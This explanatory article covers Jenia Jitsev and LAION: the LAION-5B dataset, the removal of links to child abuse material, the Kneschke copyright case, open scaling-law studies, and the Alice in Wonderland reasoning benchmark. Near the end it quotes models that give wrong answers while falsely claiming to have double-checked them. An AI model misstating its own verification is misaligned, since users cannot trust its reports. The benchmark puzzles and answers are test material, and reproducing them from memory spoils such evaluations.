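# Jenia Jitsev on open foundation models, LAION and publicly funded compute

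## Who is Jenia Jitsev, and what has LAION built?

Jenia Jitsev is a machine-learning researcher at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and a co-founder of LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a nonprofit association that releases free datasets and AI models. Its best-known release, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used parts of that list to train it. Jitsev argues that people outside the large AI companies should be able to repeat and check the training of such systems, and that doing so requires public supercomputers.

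Jitsev studied computer science and psychology at the University of Bonn and earned his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt. According to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the German research association that includes Jülich, he came to Jülich in 2013 to work on neuroscience and medicine and moved to the supercomputing centre in 2017. He heads the centre's Scalable Learning & Multi-Purpose AI Lab.

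### LAION and the argument for openness

LAION began as a reaction to DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI announced but did not share. In a March 2023 Jülich interview, published by Helmholtz as *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, Jitsev recalled wanting a similar model that scientists could study, and finding people online who wanted the same. One was Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg. A Bloomberg profile, reprinted in The Star as *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, describes LAION as Schuhmann's "passion project", run with a small team of volunteers.

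Lists of the founders differ a little. LAION's *Team* page gives Schuhmann as organisational lead, Jitsev as scientific lead and Richard Vencu as engineering lead. It also lists Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk as founders and three more people as founding members, including Jitsev's Jülich colleague Mehdi Cherti. Falling Walls' *LAION*, an entry by the science foundation that gave the group a prize in 2023, adds Jan Ebert and leaves out two of the others. It puts the wider community at more than 25,000 people, though most are presumably members of a chat server and not contributors. Some volunteers collected and filtered image links on their own computers. Jülich supplied supercomputer time, and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI gave money and storage.

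Jitsev said in the interview that the striking abilities of recent models appear only in very large training runs, and that for a long time only companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI could pay for those. These companies, he argued, do not publish their results in a form that other scientists can reproduce. Outsiders cannot test or experiment on the models, so they cannot confirm that the reported abilities exist. He also considered this a safety problem, because no independent party can check how a company made a model or which data it used.

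A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on 400 million examples to match images with captions. OpenAI let anyone download CLIP's trained parameters, or weights, but did not release the training data. This makes CLIP an open-weight model, a term that applies whether or not the data and training code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and evaluation code, so that others can repeat the training.

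Open weights are enough for a scientist who only wants to test how a model behaves. Repeating the training, or finding out what went into it, takes the data as well. LAION (2024) makes the same distinction, and names Llama, Mistral and Gemma as models whose weights are public but whose findings nobody can reproduce. (It files CLIP with the closed models, next to GPT and Claude, which is a bit harsh: LAION built its own datasets with CLIP's downloaded weights.)

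### How LAION made its datasets

LAION began with data. It built both of its large image collections from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008. Web pages often give an image a short description, called alt-text, which screen readers speak aloud to blind users. LAION's software searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alt-text and downloaded each image from its original address. It then dropped alt-text shorter than five characters, files smaller than five kilobytes, and duplicates.

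Many of the remaining captions had nothing to do with their pictures, so the team used CLIP to filter them out. CLIP converts an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a caption into another vector with the same number of entries. If the image and caption belong together, the vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the first dataset, the team looked through samples, chose a cut-off of 0.3 and discarded every pair below it. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues report in *LAION-400M* (2021), a paper Jitsev co-wrote, that this left 413 million pairs.

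LAION-5B repeated the procedure at more than ten times the size. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which lists Jitsev among its senior authors, describes about 300 small cloud machines working in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes. At that pace, 50 billion images take roughly four to six months. The team set the cut-off at 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others, and the filter removed around 90 per cent of the 50 billion. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages. The software could not identify a language for the remaining 1.27 billion, often because the caption was just the name of a product or a place. No other public collection of English image-text pairs was even a twentieth of this size, though Google had a private one of 6.6 billion.

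LAION released links to images, not the images themselves. Each record contains the image's address, caption, dimensions and similarity score, along with two estimates between 0 and 1 of how likely the image is to be pornographic or to have a watermark. Users can download the images with a tool LAION supplies, so LAION does not have to distribute other people's photographs. This makes work somewhat harder to reproduce, because links die and two laboratories that download a year apart will get slightly different training sets.

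Another weakness is that LAION-5B, an open dataset, was filtered with CLIP, a model whose training data nobody outside OpenAI has seen. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that the dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. Jitsev said in the interview that later tests had worked without the filter, though with somewhat lower performance, which more data might make up for.

Other groups quickly began using the data. Stable Diffusion's developers used the English part of LAION-5B, a high-resolution subset, and a subset of images that a simple model had rated as attractive. Google trained its Imagen generator partly on LAION-400M. The LAION-5B paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in late 2022. Jitsev thinks one of the main reasons was that it used OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation of CLIP, to show that freely available web data could produce models about as good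 as the closed ones. The paper strongly recommended academic use only and warned against deploying models trained on the data without careful study. Commercial developers did not treat this advice as binding.

### Links to child abuse material

The authors labeled offensive images and left them in the list so that researchers could study them. They relied on a filter built on CLIP's vectors to remove illegal images, but it missed some.

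David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began searching for child sexual abuse material in a public dataset in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the dataset's captions and tipped Thiel off. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes how Thiel combined four techniques. Two compare hashes, or fingerprints, of images with databases of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system, also recognises similar pictures. The third technique searched the dataset for an image's nearest neighbours, and the fourth used machine-learning classifiers to flag further candidates.

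The researchers did not look at abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

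LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that the datasets "offer only links to content on the public web", and that it had filtered for illegal material before release. The point about links is correct, but it is little help to a laboratory that downloaded the linked images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had abuse images on their disks unless they had taken extraordinary measures. At least one person at LAION already knew of the risk. Vencu had written on the group's chat server that the team had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse*.

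LAION complained that it first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication. The complaint seems fair, since security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act, but it has no bearing on how the links got in.

The repair took eight months. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain provided 2.2 million hashes of known material, the Canadian centre 14 million, and Thiel a further 3,114. By luck LAION already had hashes for the images behind its own links. It had computed them in early 2023 for a different reason, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker might corrupt a dataset by changing the images its links lead to. LAION could therefore compare list with list, and nobody had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. (The matches from the three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because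 the lists overlap.)

LAION's claim that 2,236 is a strict upper bound on the links to possible abuse material is too strong. LAION argues that many of these links were already dead, but the number covers only what its partner organisations knew of by July 2024. The hashes LAION used match only identical files, so they would have missed a resized copy. Thiel's tally of suspected entries was higher.

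LAION went further than the lists. Nearly all the matches had scored above 0.99 on its pornography estimate, so it also removed entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in the caption, about 1 per cent of the dataset. A stricter version uses a cutoff of 0.45 and removes about 3 per cent. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs, somewhat fewer than those percentages would leave. Users must give their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading it. Jitsev announced it on X as the first web-scale dataset of its kind thoroughly cleaned of links to suspected abuse material known to LAION's partners. Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements but had reservations, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

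Both sides can cite this episode. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it, while outsiders can't run the same check on the 400 million pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. The Stanford team scanned no other dataset, so others may have clean reputations only because nobody has checked them. Google had also given LAION's data roughly the kind of scrutiny Jitsev asks for. It found pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes, and held back Imagen in 2022 as a result, Fortune (2023) reported.

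But the same openness gave an unknown number of people access to the links for more than a year, and the links cannot be recalled. LAION admits on its *Questions, answered* page that it cannot act on old releases that circulate by torrent. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes more generally that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts it.

The case is most clearly an argument against releasing a dataset first and checking it later. According to LAION, the roughly 1,000 links Stanford validated were already well known to child-protection groups. If LAION had asked those groups for their hash lists in 2022, it could have removed many of the links before publication without making the dataset less open. LAION now recommends this to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. Community scrutiny did eventually find the problem, but it is a poor substitute for checking before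 release, because nobody can undo the release.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The copyright dispute concerns one photograph, which the German photographer Robert Kneschke had put online through a stock agency. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In the second half of 2021 LAION's software downloaded the agency's preview image, compared the image with its description, and kept the link and the description for the dataset. Kneschke sued for an injunction. LAION replies that its datasets are indexes to the internet, that it discarded the pictures after computing their scores, and that the law lets research organisations do this.

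German law has two relevant exceptions for text and data mining, which the statute defines as automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns and trends. Section 44b of the Copyright Act is the general exception. Companies can use it too, but rights holders can opt out, and for works online the opt-out is valid only if it is machine-readable. Section 60d covers scientific research by organisations with non-commercial purposes, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

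The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, as reported in IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The city's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). It held that both the research exception and the general exception applied. Either was enough for LAION, but only the general exception could protect a company that wanted to copy LAION's procedure.

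CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, summarizes the appeal court's reasoning. The judges agreed with Kneschke that the download was a reproduction. They held that comparing a picture with its caption is already data mining, regardless of how anyone later uses the dataset. The agency's ban was in ordinary prose, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could read it as an opt-out in 2021. Software reads prose far better now, so a court might judge a more recent download differently. The court also found that commercial developers' use of the dataset did not disqualify LAION from the research exception, because an open-source approach makes results available to everyone.

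LAION's success in Hamburg does not settle whether training a model on the pictures is lawful. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's commentary, contrasts the Hamburg ruling with a Munich judgment against OpenAI, in which the court found that training on copyrighted works and reproducing them in a model's output can infringe copyright. The Hamburg ruling therefore offers only limited reassurance to a laboratory that downloads LAION's links and trains on the images.

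Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The photographer's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software had examined one image and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the procedure a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction but left open whether an exception justified it, according to an agency report published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Because the German rules implement an EU directive, the judges may have to put questions to the European Court of Justice before they can rule, which could delay a final judgment considerably. They are due to announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

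## What does fully open training let researchers measure?

LAION's datasets let people outside the big companies measure how fast a model improves with scale, which used to require private data. They could train the same kind of model dozens of times, at different sizes and on different amounts of data. Researchers usually fit a scaling law to the results, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Jitsev has co-written such studies for images, text and sound.

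### CLIP training and the power law

CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors come from two separate networks. To train them, a developer feeds in a large batch of captioned images, and the software adjusts both networks so that each image moves closer to its own caption and away from the rest of the batch. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(t·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(t·s(i, j)) ]

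where t is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The captions get the same treatment in the other direction. LAION's batches held up to 88,000 pairs, so each image had one right caption and tens of thousands of wrong ones.

A trained CLIP model can sort photographs into categories without having had labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Another common test is retrieval, in which the model ranks images by how well they fit a caption and succeeds if the right image is in the top five.

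Error on such tests often follows a power law:

error = A × C^(−α)

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. A sets the overall level of the error, and α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. On logarithmic axes the relationship is a straight line with slope −α, and every doubling of compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−α).

In an example with invented numbers, method 1 has error 0.50 × C^(−0.10) and method 2 has error 0.60 × C^(−0.15). At C = 10, method 1 looks better, with an error of 39.7 per cent against 42.5. The lines cross where C^0.05 = 1.2, near C = 38, and at C = 1,000 method 2 is ahead, with 21.3 per cent against 25.1. A laboratory that compared the two only at C = 10 would pick the wrong method for every large run. Another pair of runs at C = 20 would have shown the gap narrowing to 1.2 points.

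### OpenCLIP in 2022

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues fitted this formula to OpenCLIP models trained on LAION's data. Jitsev was both a joint first author and a joint senior author. The study is now mainly of historical interest because some of the same people have since redone it with far more runs.

The researchers used five model sizes, from about 150 million parameters to more than a billion, and three datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Each training run processed 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats. They lacked the compute to try every combination, so they trained each of the two largest models on only one dataset and for one training length. The best model classified 78.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.5 per cent for OpenAI's best CLIP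 model at the same image resolution.

The more interesting result came from comparing slopes. With CLIP's weights public, the team could test OpenAI's models alongside its own. These are the fitted values of α, where a higher number means faster improvement:

| Test | OpenAI's data | LAION's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.13 |
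| MS-COCO retrieval | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Flickr30K retrieval | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Doubling compute thus cut ImageNet error by about 10 per cent with OpenAI's data and 7 per cent with LAION's, but LAION's data had the advantage on retrieval. The architectures were identical and the training recipes were nearly the same. Batch sizes differed, but control runs suggested that this had little effect. Cherti and colleagues therefore suspected that the difference came from the data. OpenAI may have selected images that resemble ImageNet's, whereas LAION had filtered its pairs by how well the image and caption match, which is roughly what retrieval tests measure.

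This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI's side of the comparison rests on three models, and nobody outside OpenAI could add a fourth without its private data. The LAION team could vary whatever it liked on its own side, and found that its smaller models gained nothing from moving from 400 million pairs to 2.3 billion until they had trained on 34 billion samples. Anyone who had stopped at 13 billion samples would have concluded that the extra data didn't help.

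### OpenCLIP against openMaMMUT

Another weakness of the 2022 study was that its models went over the same data about 17 times to reach 34 billion samples, and models learn less from repeated data. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) kept nearly all their runs to 3 billion samples or fewer, so that no example came up more than about three times. Jitsev led the project.

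They wanted to know whether to train with CLIP's method or with MaMMUT, a 2023 design that also learns to write captions. MaMMUT's text network makes two passes. One turns the caption into a vector, as CLIP does, and the other predicts the caption word by word using the image. The training loss is the sum of the losses from the two passes. MaMMUT had no open-source version, so the team wrote one, openMaMMUT.

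For each method, they used 15 model configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples, and tuned the batch size and learning rate separately at each scale. In 2022, a lack of compute had limited tuning. They trained on three open datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp-1.4B, DFN-1.4B and Re-LAION-1.4B. Re-LAION-1.4B contains what they could download from the English part of LAION's cleaned dataset, where about 30 per cent of the links were already dead.

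They then kept the best model at each level of compute and fitted a slightly longer formula:

error = A × (C + B)^(−α) + E

E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, for instance because some test images have wrong or ambiguous labels. B flattens the curve at the low end, where a barely trained model is close to guessing. With C in GFLOPs, or billions of operations, the ImageNet fits on DataComp-1.4B have A = 57.9, α = 0.227 and E = 0.111 for OpenCLIP, and A = 80.0, α = 0.233 and E = 0.076 for openMaMMUT. (The published values of B, 18.4 and 19.1, only make sense as natural logarithms. They then come to between 100 and 200 million GFLOPs.)

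The exponents are almost the same, so on their own they don't show which method is better. At 10^10 GFLOPs, the curves put OpenCLIP's error at about 42 per cent and openMaMMUT's at 45. At 10^11 the methods are level at just under 30 per cent, and at 10^12 openMaMMUT is ahead with 20 per cent against 22. The curves therefore cross, as they did in the invented example. The crossing fell between 10^10 and 10^11 GFLOPs, or close to that range, on all three datasets, for both classification and retrieval. It came earlier, around 10^9, when the team fine-tuned the models to outline objects in images.

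To test the curves' predictions, the team fitted the curves to runs below 2.5 × 10^11 GFLOPs and compared the predictions with the results of six larger runs. All six predictions of ImageNet accuracy were within 1.4 percentage points of the results, but four of the six results fell outside the stated 95 per cent intervals. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the curve but leave out the scatter of individual runs, so they are too narrow to forecast any one model.

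The last test was of a full-sized openMaMMUT, trained on 12.8 billion samples. The formula predicted 82.0 per cent on ImageNet, but the model reached 80.3. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since the run went through DataComp-1.4B about nine times. That is plausible, but repetition can explain the whole shortfall only if it hurts openMaMMUT more than OpenCLIP. An OpenCLIP model that had repeated the same data just as often scored 79.2 per cent against a prediction of 79.6. At this size, openMaMMUT's advantage was about one point, roughly half the predicted gap, and it took a fifth more compute.

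Researchers can also use the same runs to rank the datasets. DataComp-1.4B gave better classification than Re-LAION-1.4B and about equal retrieval. The old contrast between OpenAI's data and LAION's reappeared, though still with only three OpenAI models. DFN-1.4B scored highest on both tests, but those runs stopped at 300 million samples. DFN's makers had also filtered their data with a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the two benchmarks in the comparison, which gave DFN an advantage.

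The result on SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss function, is perhaps the most useful to other developers. SigLIP's developers had trained it on a private dataset of 10 billion pairs and reported that it beats CLIP. When the team trained both on DataComp-1.4B, SigLIP did no better than CLIP and possibly a little worse.

The authors note that nearly all their tests are zero-shot, and that open datasets of 1.4 billion pairs are too small to check the curves at much larger scales without heavy repetition. They also did not try other training objectives or fit separate laws for the image and text networks. The method takes a lot of compute, about 2.3 million GPU hours in total, which rules out testing every design choice this way. A constant learning rate lets one run supply measurements at many training lengths, which they say saves 98 per cent of the compute. Their figures for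 DataComp-1.4B, 372,000 GPU hours against 1.03 million, suggest a saving closer to two-thirds, though the two sets of runs may not match exactly.

### The same approach for text and sound

DataComp, a 2023 benchmark, reversed the experiment by fixing the model and training recipe and having participants compete to choose the best data. The choice of data can matter a lot. The 79.2 per cent OpenCLIP model above was trained on data from DataComp, while the same architecture had reached 75.2 per cent on LAION's data after more than twice as much training.

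Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *DataComp-LM*, with Jitsev as one of several dozen co-authors. They extracted 240 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from Common Crawl and let participants filter them. Their own best selection used a simple classifier to score each document's quality. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the selected text got 64 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 66 per cent but used 6.6 times as much compute to train.

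A different problem is that developers rarely train in the way scaling laws assume. For a fixed budget, the lowest loss comes from roughly 20 tokens per parameter. But small models are cheaper to run, so companies train them for much longer than that, which researchers call over-training. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, a paper Jitsev also co-wrote, trained 104 models to see whether the laws still hold. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, their formula for the loss is

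L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The exponent η does not depend on M, so over-training shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Researchers can therefore still use small runs to predict the results of large ones. The team predicted the loss of a model trained on 640 tokens per parameter to within 0.7 per cent, using runs with a 300th of the compute.

A laboratory with a new dataset or method also needs something to compare it with. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), with Jitsev among the main contributors, provide reference models in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of four sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine datasets with one recipe, and released the weights, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Their best model roughly matches Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B on 11 tests with an eleventh of the compute. The two models differ in data and recipe,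 so this is a reference point rather than a controlled comparison.

These baselines, known as Open-Sci-Ref, include another real crossing. Most of the datasets keep their rank at every model size. MixtureVitae, which consists largely of openly licensed text with a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, is near the bottom at 130 million parameters and in the middle group at 1.7 billion. A laboratory that screened datasets with small models alone would have thrown it out. (Its gains come almost entirely from two of the 11 tests, which seem to reward exposure to instructions, so it may not be as good as its average.)

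In November 2026 LAION applied the method to audio with CLAP2, which matches recordings with descriptions. LAION's announcement presents it as the counterpart to LAION-5B and OpenCLIP. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026), on which Jitsev is a senior author, reports training five model sizes on 365 million pairs and fitting the same formula as in the openMaMMUT study. Error fell by about 4 per cent with each doubling of compute, and a fit to the smaller runs accurately predicted the five largest on the curve. Scores on speech and music were still improving at the largest scale, while scores on other sounds stopped improving at about a seventieth of that compute, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

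### Is openness required?

A company can use the approach in the openMaMMUT comparison without opening its pipeline, by holding its private data fixed, swapping the method and fitting the same curves. Companies do work this way, and Gadre and colleagues name GPT-4 and Google's PaLM among the models whose developers extrapolated from small runs. Nezhurina and colleagues' conclusion that the approach "relies crucially on the whole pipeline to be fully open" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

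Without open data, outsiders can't tell whether a model is better because of its method or its data, or check anyone else's answer. SigLIP's weights are public, so anyone could confirm its scores, but researchers had to train models on shared data to find that its new loss function probably wasn't the reason for those scores. Researchers could tell from the open weights of OpenAI's CLIP that its data scaled differently, but they couldn't find out why without the data itself.

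Published scaling laws are hard to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on the subject. Forty described the training setup, but only 28 explained how they fitted the curve. Nineteen supplied analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or model checkpoints behind the fit.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and comparatively little on more data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow at about the same rate, so developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained on far too little text. Another group then failed to recover the DeepMind law from the paper's description. In 2024 Tomer Porian, Jitsev and others traced the disagreement between the two laws to details such as the learning-rate schedule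 and which parameters to count, and reproduced both results by changing those details.

That episode supports Jitsev only in part. The 2024 team needed the means to train its own models, not OpenAI's weights or DeepMind's data. Many of the gaps in the survey are also mundane. For example, fifteen papers do not explain how they counted parameters or compute, which an extra page in the appendix would fix without anyone releasing a dataset. Better reporting would achieve a good part of what Jitsev wants from openness, though it would not have settled the SigLIP question.

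Open release doesn't guarantee that others will repeat the work. A 2025 paper confirmed the 2022 result, but Cherti, Beaumont and Jitsev co-wrote both papers, so this is closer to a group checking its own work than to an outside replication.

### Do the laws hold at the frontier?

The most serious objection is that the Open-Sci-Ref models are small. The largest have 1.7 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extended before it fails. Only 13 of those papers trained models above 2 billion parameters.

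Some of the evidence suggests that small training runs are a decent guide to somewhat larger ones. The over-training prediction spanned a factor of 300 in compute. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data. Scores at 7 billion parameters correlated with scores at 400 million at r = 0.84 and with scores at 3 billion at r = 0.98.

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 language tasks almost perfectly for one large model, but when they dropped a single mid-sized model from the fit, the prediction was off by more than 10 per cent. Forecasts for individual tasks were often much worse, even with the full fit. The floor E is a particular worry because it dominates at large scale but is hard to estimate from small runs. In the openMaMMUT study's test of outlining objects, the fitted floor is 0.47 for OpenCLIP and 0.50 for openMaMMUT. If those two curves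 are extended, they cross a second time near 6 × 10^12 GFLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest models in that test, and OpenCLIP is predicted to be better from there on. The second crossing may well be an accident of the fit, but nobody can rule out a real one without training models at that scale.

These laws describe only the first stage of training, before developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Gadre and colleagues do not establish how much of an advantage remains after that later stage, and the Open-Sci-Ref tests do not cover mathematical reasoning, code or long documents.

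The objection is right that a curve fitted at 1.7 billion parameters is no basis for predicting what a frontier model will do. It is weaker against how Jitsev's group mostly uses the curves, which is to choose between two methods or datasets for a run perhaps ten or a hundred times larger. Even then, a large run at the end is worth doing, as the shortfall of the full-sized openMaMMUT showed. Only the companies can currently test whether the same rankings hold at the frontier, because they have the compute and the private data, and they seldom publish the runs that would settle it.

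## Do language models reason as well as their benchmark scores suggest?

Scaling laws often predict scores on standard tests, so they are only as informative as those tests. Jitsev argues that the tests make language models look more reliable than they are. The main evidence is that most leading models of early 2024 failed a puzzle about a girl's brothers and sisters.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

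The puzzle, called the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem, is to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because he has the same sisters as Alice, plus Alice herself. If Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister, for example, each brother has 2 sisters.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues found in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026) that GPT-4 almost always solved the version of the question with 1 sister but almost never the version with 4. Marianna Nezhurina, who works with Jitsev at Jülich, came up with the question, and Jitsev led the project.

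The team put each version to GPT-4 60 times. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n trials is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a success rate is largest at p = 0.5, where 60 trials give √(0.25 / 60), or about 0.065. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most about 0.09. GPT-4's swing was close to 1, so chance can't explain it.

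The swing may still exaggerate the underlying problem. The team ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes output much less random. In effect, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the tenth power and rescales the results. A model that gives the token "5" a probability of 40 per cent and "4" a probability of 60 will then pick "5" less than 2 per cent of the time. With the probabilities reversed, it will pick "5" about 98 per cent of the time. A fairly modest shift in preference can therefore look like a collapse. (This is only a rough picture, since a full answer contains many tokens, and the paper reports that other settings produced the same main pattern.)

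GPT-4 usually answered 4 to the version with 4 sisters, leaving out Alice, so asking many times and taking the most common answer would not have helped. The mistake is a little surprising, because adding the two numbers in that question happens to give the right answer.

The full experiment used four pairs of numbers and three types of prompt. One prompt simply asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and the last allowed only the final number. Each model answered every combination at least 30 times. Excluding the number-only prompt, the average proportion of correct answers was 0.589 for GPT-4o, 0.507 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.480 for GPT-4. Most other models scored far lower, and some never gave a right answer.

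Cohere's Command R+ scored 76 per cent on MMLU, an academic multiple-choice exam, but zero on AIW. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that MMLU is a poor guide to basic reasoning and suggest using AIW to rank models. But their own AIW results put the small Llama 2 7B (0.13) slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (0.10), a ranking that few people who had used both would have agreed with.

Wrong answers often came with confident explanations. Claude 3 Opus, told to check its work, answered 4 instead of 5 and added that it had "double-checked the reasoning" and found no mistakes. Llama 3 70B called the question "a classic lateral thinking puzzle" and counted Alice as her own sister. A user who did not know the answer would have little reason to doubt either response.

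### What the control questions rule out

A model might fail for a dull reason, such as misreading numbers or not knowing how families work. The team therefore kept the opening statement and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, which requires an understanding of family relations but no arithmetic.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, a simple sum.
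- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, as in the original, and the model has to recognise that Alice is a girl.

Models that scored near zero on AIW did well on these questions, and most of the large swings disappeared. The question about the number of girls is the most useful control, because it needs the same facts and the same sum as AIW. It leaves out the change of viewpoint, in which Alice goes from being the person with sisters to being one of the sisters.

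So the controls rule out most of the mundane explanations, but they do not establish the paper's own explanation, that models fail to recognise the same problem when the numbers change. A model that is merely bad at changing viewpoint, and often nearly undecided between answering M and M + 1, could produce similar results. NuminaMath-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, was also an exception, because its accuracy swung strongly even when counting girls.

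### Was the question in the training data?

Benchmark questions that appear in training data inflate scores. Jitsev's group suspects that this test-set leakage explains part of the gap between benchmark scores and results on AIW.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved nearly every version of the published question and also did well when the team replaced Alice with Bob. But its success rate collapsed when the team tried AIW Ext, a then unpublished variant about Alice and her brother Bob. In one version, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, Bob plus his 6 brothers.

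The researchers tested whether leakage could produce this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero on AIW, on examples generated from the AIW template. Its success rate rose to nearly 1 on most versions of the original and on the Bob version, but the model still did poorly on AIW Ext.

That makes leakage a plausible explanation for Claude's results, but it doesn't prove that leakage occurred. The team dates the question's release to May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 21 June, so Anthropic had at most about seven weeks to train on it, though similar riddles may have been on the web for years. AIW Ext also differs from the original question because it describes two people and includes a number that the solver has to ignore. Claude 3 Opus got about half of the original questions right and also did poorly on AIW Ext. It was released in March 2024, so it cannot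 have learned the original from the team's publication.

Anyone with access to Anthropic's training data could search it for the question, but outsiders can only compare scores and guess whether it is there. Jitsev wants open datasets to settle disputes of this kind.

Leakage also can't explain every high score. NuminaMath-7B won a mathematics competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-style problems that the organisers had kept private, then scored close to zero on AIW. This suggests that its skill at competition mathematics did not carry over to a simple question about a family. The AIW paper goes further and treats the result as refuting the claim that the model could handle olympiad mathematics, but the model did solve those 29 problems.

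### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, did much better. The team tested them on newer questions, because the original might by then have been in their training data. One was AIW Friends, which Jitsev wrote. It replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends.

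The scores below are success rates. AIME24 is an American contest for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of advanced school problems.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.890 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
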